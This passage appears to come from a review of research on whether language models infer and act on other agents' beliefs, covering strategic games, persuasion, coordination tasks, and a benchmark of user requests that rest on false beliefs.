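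They then told a better model, Llama-3 70B, which move the partner was about to make, so it only had to pick the winning reply. Its regret was 0.238, or 0.153 when the prompt also stressed maximizing the reward. The learning program's regret was 0.083, even though it had to discover both the rules and the partner's habit.

Riemer and colleagues attribute the remaining losses to difficulty with reasoning over long prompts, which contained the payoff table and up to 100 rounds of history. Removing parts of the prompt gave mixed support for this explanation. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, regret fell to 0.103 without the payoff table. Without the history, when the model had only the rules and the partner's next move, regret rose to 1.275, which is worse than random play. Prompt length cannot explain that increase. The model seems to have relied on seeing which replies had won before, and to have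 been poor at working out the winning reply from the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, removing either part cut regret from 0.767 to less than 0.25, which is consistent with the model having difficulty with the full prompt.

### Good play without good prediction

The distilled DeepSeek-R1 model in the table shows the opposite pattern. It is a reasoning model trained on the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Its regret of 0.074 was about as low as the learning program's, yet it predicted only 63.7% of its partner's moves. If it had acted on those predictions, it would have lost 0.544 per round.

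A player can choose winning moves without predicting the other player. For example, a player who repeats whatever won last time will beat a partner who always plays rock. The learning program picks its moves in much the same way, and it bases its predictions on a separate count that it doesn't use to choose moves. Riemer and colleagues did not establish how the DeepSeek model chose its moves, but they suggest that training for reasoning may have damaged its ability to predict. The model also made its predictions in response to a separate prompt, so it may have worked out more about its partner while choosing a move than when asked for a prediction.

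*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) examines what a model works out while choosing a move. Das and Dube had a 14-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 model play 30-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In any single round, a player earns more by defecting, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Das and Dube cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it what kind of opponent it faced and what it would play.

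The model's answer about its opponent usually became final before its choice of move. Against an opponent who always cooperated, the answer stopped changing about 40% of the way through the reasoning, while the move became final only at about 98%. The model generally played better when it identified the opponent correctly, but it sometimes played well without doing so. When the opponent moved at random, the model identified it correctly only 26% of the time but still gave the best move a probability of 0.87. The model tends to defect when it is unsure, and defecting is the best reply to random moves.

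That explanation does not apply to Rock, Paper, Scissors, where no move is a safe default. But it shows how a high score can come from a habit that happens to suit the opponent.

The larger DeepSeek model was much less reliable against partners that played in the style of "tit-for-tat" (copying the other player's last move). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it predicted 88.9% of such a partner's moves but lost 4.789 points per round. It would have lost 0.945 if it had acted on its predictions. In another game, the same model played well without predicting well.

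The results of Das and Dube suggest one way a model can predict well and still play badly. After several rounds of mutual defection, a tit-for-tat opponent looks just like one who always defects, and their model increasingly confused the two. Both opponents will defect next, so the confusion does not make predictions of the next move less accurate. But tit-for-tat would return to cooperation if the model cooperated first, and a model that has mistaken it for a permanent defector will never try cooperating. To choose well, a player has to know how the opponent would respond to moves the player has not made, which accuracy on the next move does not measure.

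### Repeated games with newer models

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested models on games with randomly generated payoffs, which they could not have memorized. The opponent chose between two actions with fixed probabilities, which the model could estimate from the history. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement from random to optimal play. Three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, would have earned more by making the best reply to their own stated estimates of those probabilities.

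Part of the gap between the models' stated beliefs and their actions came from a preference, unrelated to the opponent, for whichever action was labeled "A". When the best reply was A, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9, but they gave much less to a best reply labeled B. Swapping the labels showed that the preference followed the letter, not the position in the list. The prompt asked for only the letter, so the models could not write out their reasoning. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely closed in games with two actions but reopened when Sobotka and colleagues added a third.

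For the full GPT-5.4, working out the opponent's belief can be harder than choosing a move based on it. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested the model on a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two options. The seeker wins if both players choose the same option, and otherwise the hider wins. The opponents were programs that estimate the model's next move, so the researchers knew each opponent's belief exactly.

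When GPT-5.4 had to report these beliefs from the history, its average squared error was 0.027, about twice the 0.013 it would have scored by giving the same number every time. In a set of 54 decisions, it chose the best action 66.7% of the time when working from its own belief reports, and 96.3% of the time when Xie and colleagues replaced those reports with the opponent's true beliefs.

This seems to contradict the results for Llama-3, which still misplayed even with correct information about its partner's next move. But the tasks are difficult in different ways. A partner who has played rock 50 times is easy to predict, while these programs are harder to predict because they keep adjusting to the model. However, the model has only two options against them, so a very simple rule is enough to turn a correct prediction into the right move.

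Xie and colleagues also had models write down the opponent's strategy, its next move and the best reply before choosing. With this step, GPT-5.4 scored about 9 more points per 50-round match as hider, but there was no clear difference as seeker. An older model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored about 27 points lower as seeker and 32 lower as hider against a program that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones. The researchers then trained a smaller Qwen model on examples of good play, and its results improved in both roles against the opponent it had trained on. The trained model's forecasts of the opponent still had more than twice the error of a constant guess.

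### Persuading someone whose beliefs are hidden

Besides responding to the other player's mental states, a player can try to change them. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) calls this ability "planning theory of mind" and defines it as intervening on another agent's mental states to bring about a desired action. The paper tests this ability with a persuasion game called MindGames.

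A target has to choose among three policy proposals, each of which affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust. The target knows only five of these nine effects. A persuader knows all nine and wants the target to pick a particular proposal, but cannot lie. In one game, the persuader wants proposal A, while the target leans towards C and dislikes fast development. If the persuader reveals that A slows development and C speeds it up, the target switches to A. If the persuader also reveals the advantages of B, the target picks B instead. To win, the persuader therefore has to reveal some of the missing facts but not all.

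The target was a program that always chose the best proposal given the information it had. It answered questions about that information and its preferences truthfully but never volunteered anything. The persuader could see both on the screen in the "revealed" version of the game but had to ask about them in the "hidden" version.

The 124 human participants won 29% of the hidden games and 22% of the revealed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of the revealed games but did not do significantly better than chance in the hidden ones. Its exact score in the hidden games is unclear, because the paper reports that it scored 11 points below people, which implies 18%, but also that revealing the information raised its score by 68 points, which implies 10%.

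o1-preview failed differently from Llama-2. It used the target's beliefs and preferences very well when they were shown, but failed to ask for them when they were hidden. On the first turn of a hidden game, it revealed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. People asked about everything they needed in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%.

Moore and colleagues conclude that people have a causal model of other minds and that language models lack one. Some of their follow-up tests, however, suggest that o1-preview could plan around a target's beliefs once something prompted it to find out what they were. It won 60% of hidden games when it first saw an example of a well-played game, and 80% when it had to choose explicitly between asking and telling on each turn, though each figure comes from only 20 games. DeepSeek-R1 improved only with the explicit choice.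 Models without reasoning training asked more questions in these versions but won no more often.

A follow-up by Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested OpenAI's later model o3 and replaced the program with human targets. The targets played a role with assigned preferences in one experiment and followed their own preferences in another. The table shows how often the persuader won.

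| Target | People, hidden | o3, hidden | People, revealed | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| Person with assigned preferences | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| Person with own preferences | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 did no better than chance in the hidden games. Against people, it did at least as well as human persuaders, although its leads in the hidden games were not statistically significant. The samples were small. The 94% comes from 18 games, and the researchers discarded many others because the target's initial choice did not fit the target's preferences.

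The model achieved this even though it asked about the target's knowledge or preferences only 0.4 times per game in the hidden games with assigned preferences. Moore and colleagues calculated that the facts it disclosed in those games would have persuaded the program just 2% of the time, the same as for human persuaders. Human targets were easier to persuade because they could volunteer what they cared about and, when two proposals looked equally good, could choose the one the persuader wanted, while the program stuck to its first choice. These targets almost never chose worse than the program would have with the same facts, so they were not simply gullible.

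Persuading people therefore does not show that a model worked out what they believed. o3's failure with the program also does not prove that it cannot work out what others believe. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the same scores could come from limits on planning or memory, or from a poor fit with a target that gives no information unless asked.

### Choosing the same word without talking

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses a cooperative game in which the players, unlike partners in household or scheduling tasks, cannot communicate. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and a list of four words, and they win if they pick the same word. They need a "Schelling point", an option that each player picks because the other is most likely to expect it. Which word that is depends on what each player knows.

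In one game, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | stitches | It suits both of them |
| Only the tailor knows the other's profession | scalpel | The surgeon cannot aim for a tailor's word, so the tailor has to adapt |
| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle | It does not depend on either profession |

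Both players also know who knows what. Rocca and colleagues ran 90 games with each of 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only frontier model in the group, chose the expected word almost every time in the first two conditions. Most other models succeeded in only 20% to 30% of games when just one player knew the other's profession. That is still better than chance, since two players choosing randomly would both pick a given word 1 time in 16. The informed player usually made the mistake, with the tailor picking "fabric" or "stitches" as if the surgeon knew who the other player was.

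When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. This condition is less clear-cut than the others because "scalpel" and "bicycle" are both unrelated to a tailor's job, and "bicycle" is the better choice only because it is a more common word. Gemini also wrote the scenarios, which may have helped it guess the intended associations. There were only ten scenarios, and no people played the game for comparison.

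In an analysis of the models' written reasoning, again judged by Gemini, most failures in the one-sided condition began with a mistake about what the other player knew. But in many failed games, the reasoning described both players' knowledge correctly, and the players still chose different words.

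## Working with partners who lack information

The players in the word game of Rocca and colleagues could not talk, so the tailor had to work around the surgeon's ignorance. Partners who can talk can instead supply the missing fact, but first they have to notice that it is missing. *PARLEY* (2026), a paper on cooperative puzzles, explains why many joint tasks don't test this. If both players have the same information, each can succeed by assuming that the other sees the same things. The assumption fails only when one player has a fact that the other needs.

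When partners have different information, a team can fail a joint task because a model doesn't infer what its partner knows, or infers it but doesn't use it. The model may also use that inference and still produce a bad plan because joint tasks are hard to plan. A model with this planning problem would do just as badly if everyone knew the same things.

### Five questions about the same events

*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these causes. It adapts two existing tasks whose results a program can check, so that the people in each task don't all have the same information. In the household task, a model coordinates two simulated people who move objects around a house. In the scheduling task, it proposes meeting times for five people, some of whom have heard about changes to each other's calendars.

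The instructions for the household task include a short example. Alice and Bob are in a library, where a book lies on a shelf. Alice goes to the study. Bob brings the book there, and Alice sees him holding it before she returns to the library. Bob then puts the book on a bench in the study. Yin and colleagues test five "targets", which look like this for the book:

| Target | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
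| World | Where is the book? | On the bench |
| Access | What has Alice learned about where it is? | It was on the shelf, and later Bob had it |
| Belief | Where does Alice think it is now? | Bob still has it |
| Decision | Where would Alice go to get it? | To Bob |
| Execution | What happens when the simulator carries out the model's commands? | It depends on the commands |

Two rules fix the correct answers for access and belief. Let *e*₁, …, *e*_t be the events so far and *R* the rules about who sees and hears what. Person *a* then has the evidence *H* and the belief *b*:

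*H*_a,t = Access(*a*, *e*₁, …, *e*_t, *R*)

*b*_a,t = Update(*b*_a,0, *H*_a,t, *R*)

The model's input includes every event, but Alice's belief may depend only on the events she learned about. She keeps her old belief until new evidence changes it.

Each question goes to the model in a separate request, so an answer about beliefs, right or wrong, can't carry over into the plan.

Yin and colleagues therefore added versions of the decision task in which the prompt states the correct beliefs. If a model's errors disappear in these versions, it can make the decision when given the beliefs, and its earlier errors came from failing to infer or use them. If the errors remain, inferring the beliefs was not the main obstacle. The model may be bad at planning, or it may ignore beliefs even when the prompt states them.

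### Planning meetings around someone else's calendar

In a simplified version of the scheduling task, three people, A, B and C, want the earliest time when all of them are free. At first, everyone is free at 14:00, 15:00 and 16:00. Then B loses the 14:00 slot and C loses the 15:00 slot, and each tells only A. The correct proposals are 16:00 for A, 15:00 for B and 14:00 for C. Only A's proposal would work, but each is correct given what that person knows.

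The full task has five people, sixteen time slots and five meetings. Each slot in a calendar is free, fixed or movable at a cost. Let *c*_a(*m*, *s*) be the cost of holding meeting *m* in slot *s* according to the calendars that person *a* believes in. The model has to find five different slots that minimize

*c*_a(1, *s*₁) + *c*_a(2, *s*₂) + … + *c*_a(5, *s*₅)

without moving anything that *a* believes is fixed. It does this separately for all five people.

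On 91 stories, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the complete beliefs of all 455 people, 80 calendar entries each, without error. But only 309 of its 455 plans (67.9%) were optimal. By the subtraction formula, its report-use gap is 32.1 points, about as large as GPT-5's on SimpleToM.

Results from the versions with supplied beliefs suggest a different explanation from the one for SimpleToM. The table shows the share of optimal plans on the 67 stories for which all six models gave complete answers in every version.

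| Model | From the story alone | Beliefs supplied in words | Beliefs supplied in symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 13.1% | 31.9% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.3% | 52.8% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.3% | 83.6% | 90.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.3% | 77.3% | 84.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80.9% | 77.9% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Claude made 103 errors in 335 plans when given only the story, 76 when also given the beliefs in words, and 52 when given them in symbols instead. At least half of its errors therefore had some cause other than not knowing the beliefs. Even the improvement may have little to do with beliefs, because switching from words to symbols added no information but removed 24 errors, almost as many as the 27 removed by supplying the beliefs in words.

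A plan that moves a fixed appointment may come from ignoring a belief, but a plan that respects every appointment and costs too much usually comes from poor optimization. When Claude was given the beliefs in words, its unworkable plans fell from 65 to 33, but its needlessly expensive plans rose from 38 to 43. Much of Claude's remaining error was therefore a planning problem, which Gemini did not have.

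The scheduling scores are also weak evidence of perspective-taking. In half of the original stories, everyone hears about every change, and in the other half, the private changes seldom affect which plan is best. Yin and colleagues found that the best plan for the real calendars was also optimal for 466 of the 485 people in their main comparison. A perfect scheduler that ignored who knew what would therefore score 96.1%.

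In the other 19 cases, a person who lacked the latest news should have proposed a cheaper plan than the real calendars allowed. Gemini got all 19 right, Qwen3.5-27B got 13, and Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol got 10 each. The two smaller Qwen models got none, although Qwen3.5-9B found the best plan in 54% of the remaining 466 cases. Every model except Gemini did worse on these 19 than on the rest, as one would expect if they sometimes planned from the facts instead of the person's beliefs. But the 19 cases come from only six scheduling problems, which may have been harder for other reasons.

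A plan can also fit someone's beliefs by accident. In one story, B learns that an appointment in slot 8 has become fixed and tells only D. When asked about beliefs, Qwen3.5-27B answered that all five people knew about the change. When asked for plans, it gave everyone except D a plan that put a meeting B had to attend in slot 8. This was the best plan for A, C and E, who had not heard about the change, but it was impossible for B, who knew about it. Because the model gave all four the same plan, it probably overlooked the change for all of them and did not reason about A's ignorance.

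### Finishing a household task

The decision question in the household task is much simpler. It names a person, an object and a goal, and asks where that person would go to get the object. When the prompt supplies the beliefs, the model only has to look up the answer. Five of the six models answered all 218 of these questions correctly, and Qwen3.5-9B missed two.

In the execution test, the model has to run the household itself. It decides who does what, sends messages and tells people to explore. It can make at most 20 decisions per task. Yin and colleagues compared the models on 40 tasks, so each task is worth 2.5 points.

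| Model | Right choice, story alone | Right choice, beliefs supplied | Tasks finished, story alone | Tasks finished, beliefs supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 66.5% | 100% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.5% | 99.1% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.1% | 100% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.6% | 100% | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 83.9% | 100% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 86.2% | 100% | 92.5% | 97.5% |

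Qwen3.5-4B chose correctly every time when given the beliefs, but it finished only 8 of the 40 tasks with them. Small models may fail this badly because they don't organize the work. Qwen3.5-9B never told either person to move anything in 35 of the 40 tasks, and it issued more than 1,600 exploration commands in total. This failure would happen even if everyone knew where everything was. Qwen3.5-27B, by contrast, finished eight more tasks when given the beliefs, so a lack of correct beliefs had probably limited it. Each model ran only once per task, so Claude's one-task drop is not meaningful.

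Success in these tasks depends on what the two people know. Yin and colleagues ran three simple programs on all 43 household tasks. A program that gave instructions based on each person's beliefs finished 42 of them, while one that used the true locations finished 13. A third program, which had the people explore first, finished 39.

Part of this difference comes from an artificial rule. An assignment has to name the place where the person already believes the object is, and it can't change that belief. If Alice thinks the plates are in the cupboard, the model can't just tell her to fetch them from the dishwasher. It must first send her a separate message about where they are, whereas between people the instruction would be enough.

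A model can also complete a physical task without keeping track of what people learned along the way. In a further test, one of two people carried an object to another room, and the model then had to list what each person believed. When Claude chose the route, its list was completely correct in 25 of 35 cases. When Yin and colleagues supplied the route, the object arrived every time, but Claude's list was never completely correct. Gemini made no mistakes in either version.

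### EnactToM and its full-information check

Researchers can isolate the effect of missing information by supplying beliefs or by giving every player all the facts. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the second method to build a benchmark of 300 tasks in simulated houses, nearly all for two or three agents.

Each agent in EnactToM starts with private facts, such as which cabinet an object belongs in. It can't enter certain rooms and can send only a few messages. In more than half of the tasks, it can message only some of its partners. A team succeeds if every object and door is in the right state at the end. Half of the tasks also give agents private goals.

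An AI agent wrote the tasks, and two language models judged their quality. Juneja and colleagues then ran each task with all private facts visible to everyone and rejected it if the agents still failed. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks would have been unsolvable even with full information. The check rules out the explanation that a model couldn't find the fridge or pick up the bowl. But it doesn't isolate the use of beliefs, because agents who already know everything don't need to communicate. A team could pass the check and later fail because it was bad at rationing messages.

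After each task, the agents answered questions about what their partners knew. On the "hard" half of the benchmark, none of the seven models succeeded at any task in all three attempts, but they answered 45.0% of these questions correctly on average. Juneja and colleagues present this as a sharp gap between reporting what partners know and acting on it.

The comparison is less striking when the tasks and the belief questions are scored the same way. When three successes in a row were required, the models scored 0% on the tasks and an average of 16.4% on the belief questions. The table instead compares average scores over single attempts.

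| Model | Standard tasks: acting | Standard tasks: reporting | Hard tasks: acting | Hard tasks: reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |
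| Average | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

On the standard tasks, there is no average gap between reporting and acting, and both Gemini models acted better than they reported. The gap appears only on the hard tasks, and the way Juneja and colleagues made those tasks partly explains it. They showed the task-writing agent examples that earlier models had attempted. Those models had failed 80% of the examples used for the standard tasks and 90% of those used for the hard tasks. According to an appendix, the process also normally accepted a task only if a model failed it when the private facts were hidden. This selection lowers the acting scores without similarly lowering the reporting scores.

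All seven models' reporting scores rose on the hard tasks, with DeepSeek's going from 0% to 36.7%. The models can't have understood their partners better on harder tasks, so the belief questions were probably easier, or easier to answer in the required format. An answer had to name a relation from a fixed list and put its objects in the right order, so a model could lose points without being wrong about its partner. Some attempts were also missing for Kimi, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek, and Juneja and colleagues counted these as failures.

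As in the OpenToM benchmark, the belief questions also don't test the beliefs that the task requires. An agent might have to realize early on that its partner doesn't know which cabinet is the right one, but be asked at the end whether the partner knows that the fridge is open. It could answer correctly without having formed the useful belief. The sample is also small. The overall scores for three successes in a row move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies about 40 tasks in each half, not the 150 that Juneja and colleagues describe.

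EnactToM shows that these models coordinated very poorly on tasks that are solvable with full information, but it doesn't establish that they had correct beliefs about their partners and failed to use those beliefs.

### How the teams failed

The logs show more about what went wrong than the scores do. Juneja and colleagues read the logs of 40 failed attempts and classified 37 as failures to handle who knew what.

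In seven attempts, an agent kept a crucial fact to itself for too long. In one of them, three agents had one message each, and only the first knew that a picture frame belonged on cabinet 43. It spent 15 turns on its own chores while the second agent guessed cabinet 40 and told the third to put the frame there. The first agent spoke up only when the episode was almost over. Nobody had asked it at the start what its partners knew, so it is unclear whether it overlooked their ignorance or noticed it and carried on.

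Agents wasted their limited messages in four attempts. One agent knew the right table for a glass but could contact only one partner. It tried twice to message someone it couldn't reach, and its one successful message was about a chest of drawers. Other agents repeatedly asked partners to work in rooms those partners couldn't enter. Agents with private goals sometimes announced them immediately, which let the others block them, or pursued them in ways that hurt the team.

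The largest category with a reported count, at eight attempts, is the least convincing. In these attempts, an agent did something useful, such as opening a fridge, but never told the partner who was supposed to know about it. Only the state of the fridge counts toward success, not the partner's knowledge, so the missing message could have caused the failure only if some later action depended on it.

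Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, found similar problems in conversations between two copies of the same model. They gave one copy all the information about a puzzle, then split the information between two copies and measured the loss:

collaboration tax = score alone with all the information − score as a pair with half each

Eleven models were tested on 32 puzzles that a single model could usually solve. When two copies of a model had to work as a pair, each with half of the information, the weakest models lost about half of their score and stronger models lost less. Pairs that failed were more likely to state things that neither copy had been told, to leave missing facts unrequested, to answer without combining their information, or to accept an answer without checking it. Asking for a missing fact depends on recognizing that the partner may have it. Inventing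 a fact or leaving an answer unchecked is more general carelessness that a model could also show when working alone.

Making a model think about its partner doesn't always help. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents do household chores without sending messages. They had the agents predict their partner's next action before choosing their own, and compared performance with and without this step for four models at four levels of shared information. The prediction step lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 comparisons, although the agents mentioned their partners far more often. Letting agents see what a partner in the same room was doing worked better, and reduced wasted effort for every model. Good teamwork in such chores may therefore come from reacting to what is visible, without reasoning about beliefs, although the researchers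 never asked the agents what their partners believed.

### Guiding a partner to a hidden reward

Besides sending messages and doing chores, a person can act on a belief by pointing, walking or looking towards something that someone else hasn't noticed. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tests this with a game in a virtual room. One of two boxes contains a reward, and only a character called Marie knows which. She moves, turns and changes her facial expression over ten rounds, and answers a question in every third round. The other player wins by ending up closer to the box with the reward. Marie's task is to help the other player in half of the games and mislead them in the other half.

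Yan and colleagues ran 200 games with each of 13 models, 11 of which were vision-language models, which can process images as well as text. The same model played both characters. The second player's choice of box had no detectable link to the reward's location, except in one condition for one of the vision-language models. Some models gave no clear signals when playing Marie. Others moved reliably towards the right box, but the second player ignored them.

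In one cooperative game, Marie correctly told the other player that the treasure was in the light brown box. The other player acknowledged this, stayed almost still, and then took one step towards the dark one.

This may not be purely a failure to use a belief, even though the prompt stated what each character knew and wanted, because some of the models could barely play at all. LLaVA-7B never brought the second player closer to either box, so it scored zero in every condition. The vision-language models were also small, with at most about 15 billion parameters, and no people played for comparison. Only a system that Yan and colleagues had built earlier, with a separate program for tracking beliefs and choosing movements, succeeded throughout. Its success shows that the game is winnable, but the study provides little evidence about the larger models of late 2026. Yan and colleagues also supplied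 the "belief" in the title themselves and did not measure it, since they never scored the models' belief reports.

### Telling an unused belief from a bad plan

SimpleToM requires very little planning. Once a model has inferred that Mary doesn't know about the mold, the prediction that she will pay follows almost immediately. In a joint task, many steps separate the belief from the result, and we can't tell from a story question which of them a model would get wrong. Models with the same score for "right belief, wrong action" can have quite different problems, as Claude and Gemini do in the study by Yin and colleagues.

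When the prompt supplied the beliefs, Claude's scheduling errors often remained, but Gemini got all 218 household choices right, so the choice itself was easy for Gemini. Without the beliefs supplied, Gemini gave the wrong answer about where one of the two people would go in 26 of these situations, even though it listed both people's beliefs correctly in a separate request. These 26 cases are the study's best candidates for beliefs that a model can report but doesn't use. Because the requests were separate, though, Gemini may never have worked out the belief when it made the choice.

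One way around this problem is to record the belief and the action at the same moment. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, using the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. At each decision, they checked whether an agent's current estimate of its partner's job was right and whether the agent's own job fitted with its partner's. They call it a "belief-action gap" when the estimate is right but the agent's own job doesn't fit.

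One experiment compared two agents that used a language model to plan. One of them also had a small statistical program that tracked the partner's job and interrupted the agent when the partner did something unexpected. In an open kitchen, both agents identified the partner's job with similar accuracy (0.79 and 0.78), but the agent with the interruptions had a belief-action gap of 0.20, compared with 0.41 for the other. In a cramped kitchen where neither player could cook alone, the gaps were similar (0.42 and 0.47), and both agents played very badly.

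So the agent without interruptions often correctly tracked that its partner had started washing dishes but kept washing them too, because it had not revised its earlier choice of job. A question about a story can't test for this failure, since the model answers only once and has no earlier plan to revise.

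## Answering users whose requests rest on a mistaken belief

A programmer runs a script and gets a ModuleNotFoundError, which means Python can't find a package. The programmer assumes the package is missing and asks an AI agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the script is running in the wrong environment, one of several separate sets of packages that Python can keep. If the agent repeats the installation as asked, the error will come back.

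The example comes from *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of requests that rest on mistaken beliefs. The user sees only part of the situation, the error message, and knows little about environments, so they conclude that the package is missing and make the request. The agent receives the error message and the request, but the user doesn't state the belief. If the agent simply obeys, the user may never question the belief, because they can blame a second failure on a bad download. To help, the agent has to infer the belief from the request, notice that it may be false, and check which environment is active.

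An agent that reinstalls the package acts on the user's mistaken belief instead of the facts. Models that expect Mary to report the mold make the reverse mistake, because they predict her behavior without accounting for what she believes.

### How BASIS tests a model

Ruan and colleagues started from existing datasets and had a language model write 390 cases: 120 about personal preferences, 100 about software, 100 about education and 70 about culture. In each case, the user has a false belief and makes a request that would be sensible if the belief were true. In one culture case, a home cook tries to make hot-pot broth by dissolving sesame paste in boiling water, as if it were a stock cube. A weaker model, InternLM, suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to help the paste mix. GPT-5 explained that the paste is a dipping sauce.

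A model may also see the first 5 or 10 turns of a history in which a simulated user keeps acting on the false belief. When an attempt fails, the user assumes that they didn't try hard enough. Ruan and colleagues describe the ideal inference with Bayes' rule:

P(*b* | *o*, *g*, *τ*) ∝ P(*τ* | *o*, *g*, *b*) × P(*b* | *o*, *g*)

*b* is the belief, *o* is what the user observed, *g* is the request and *τ* is the history. Someone who reinstalls a package three times probably thinks it is missing, since someone who suspected the environment was the problem would have tried something else. The formula only describes what a good inference takes into account, and the models don't calculate these probabilities.

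Gemini 3 Flash broke each reference answer into yes-or-no criteria, and Qwen3.8-27B judged which of them a response met. A response's score is the percentage of criteria it met. Separate criteria cover the user's belief, the user's profile (such as background and habits) and the solution. In a sample of 300 responses, the judge agreed with human experts 83% to 87% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B was also one of the six models under test, so it judged its own responses, and readers should treat those scores with extra caution.

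### Asking for the belief and the solution together

In the "separate" setting, a model described the user's belief in one call and proposed a solution in a second call that did not include its earlier answer. In the "inference-guided" setting, the model received a single prompt to infer the user's belief and profile and use them in its solution. This prompt differs from the reminders in story tasks, which repeat an answer the model has already given.

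The table shows each model's scores, averaged over the four subjects.

| Model | Belief, separate | Solution, separate | Solution, guided | Solution, guided, with 10 turns of history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.6 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.9 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55.9 | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44.5 | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.0 | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
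| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B | 26.2 | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

The guided prompt raised GPT-5.6 Sol's solution score by 13.04 points, the largest gain, and Qwen3.8-27B's by 11.61. Solution scores rose in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and subject. One exception was Claude Sonnet 5 on preferences, where it described users' beliefs better (its belief score rose from 39.4 to 45.8) but gave worse solutions (its solution score fell from 31.9 to 27.5). The other was Qwen3.5-9B on software, where the solution score stayed at about 9.

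The scoring method may account for part of the gain. Ruan and colleagues instructed Gemini to include criteria that require explicitly refuting the user's misconception. An agent that switched to the right environment without mentioning the misconception could therefore lose points. Asking the agent about the user's belief in the prompt makes it more likely to correct the user explicitly.

The history made a bigger difference than the guided prompt, and ten turns of it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by another 31 points. In the history, the user's approach fails repeatedly, which is evidence about the problem as well as the user. Without the history, the cases are hard for a reason unrelated to theory of mind, because the observation has to fit both the false belief and the true cause. A real agent could run a command to see which environment is active, but a model in BASIS can only propose a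 solution.

### How much of the failure lies in inferring the belief

In the separate setting, GPT-5.6 Sol's belief score is 21 points higher than its solution score. The two scores use different criteria, and a good solution also requires knowing the true cause, so this difference isn't a report-use gap. With ten turns of history, the difference shrinks to less than a point, but that doesn't mean the model used every belief it inferred.

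No model met more than 56% of the belief criteria on average in the separate setting, far below most models' scores on SimpleToM's awareness questions. Those questions needed only a "no", while BASIS requires a model to work out what the user believes and state it. Much of the failure is therefore in identifying the user's belief, before the model has to use it.

In one experiment, Ruan and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, descriptions of the user's belief and profile from a pool of three models. The judge picked the best descriptions using the same criteria it used for scoring. Without any history, these better inferences raised Qwen3-8B's solution score from 7.5 to 19.4 on culture but only from 8.4 to 11.6 on software, and the model still missed most of the criteria.

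Some individual failures look more like a model misusing a user's belief that it has inferred correctly. In one software case, a developer can't open a database from the command line and asks the agent to rewrite the paths to some certificate files. The real cause is that the program never passes on the certificate settings. Qwen3-8B correctly described the developer's belief that the paths were the problem, then gave the same diagnosis itself.

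### Whether the belief makes the difference

Ruan and colleagues also tried ordinary step-by-step prompting, to check whether models improve simply because they write more before answering. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.0 with step-by-step prompting, barely more than its 24.4 with a plain request and far less than its 37.5 with the guided prompt. Qwen3.8-27B scored 20.7 with step-by-step prompting and 31.2 with the guided prompt. General reasoning therefore doesn't fully explain the guided prompt's gains. But the guided prompt also contains a hint that the user's beliefs matter, which is very useful in a benchmark where those beliefs are always wrong.

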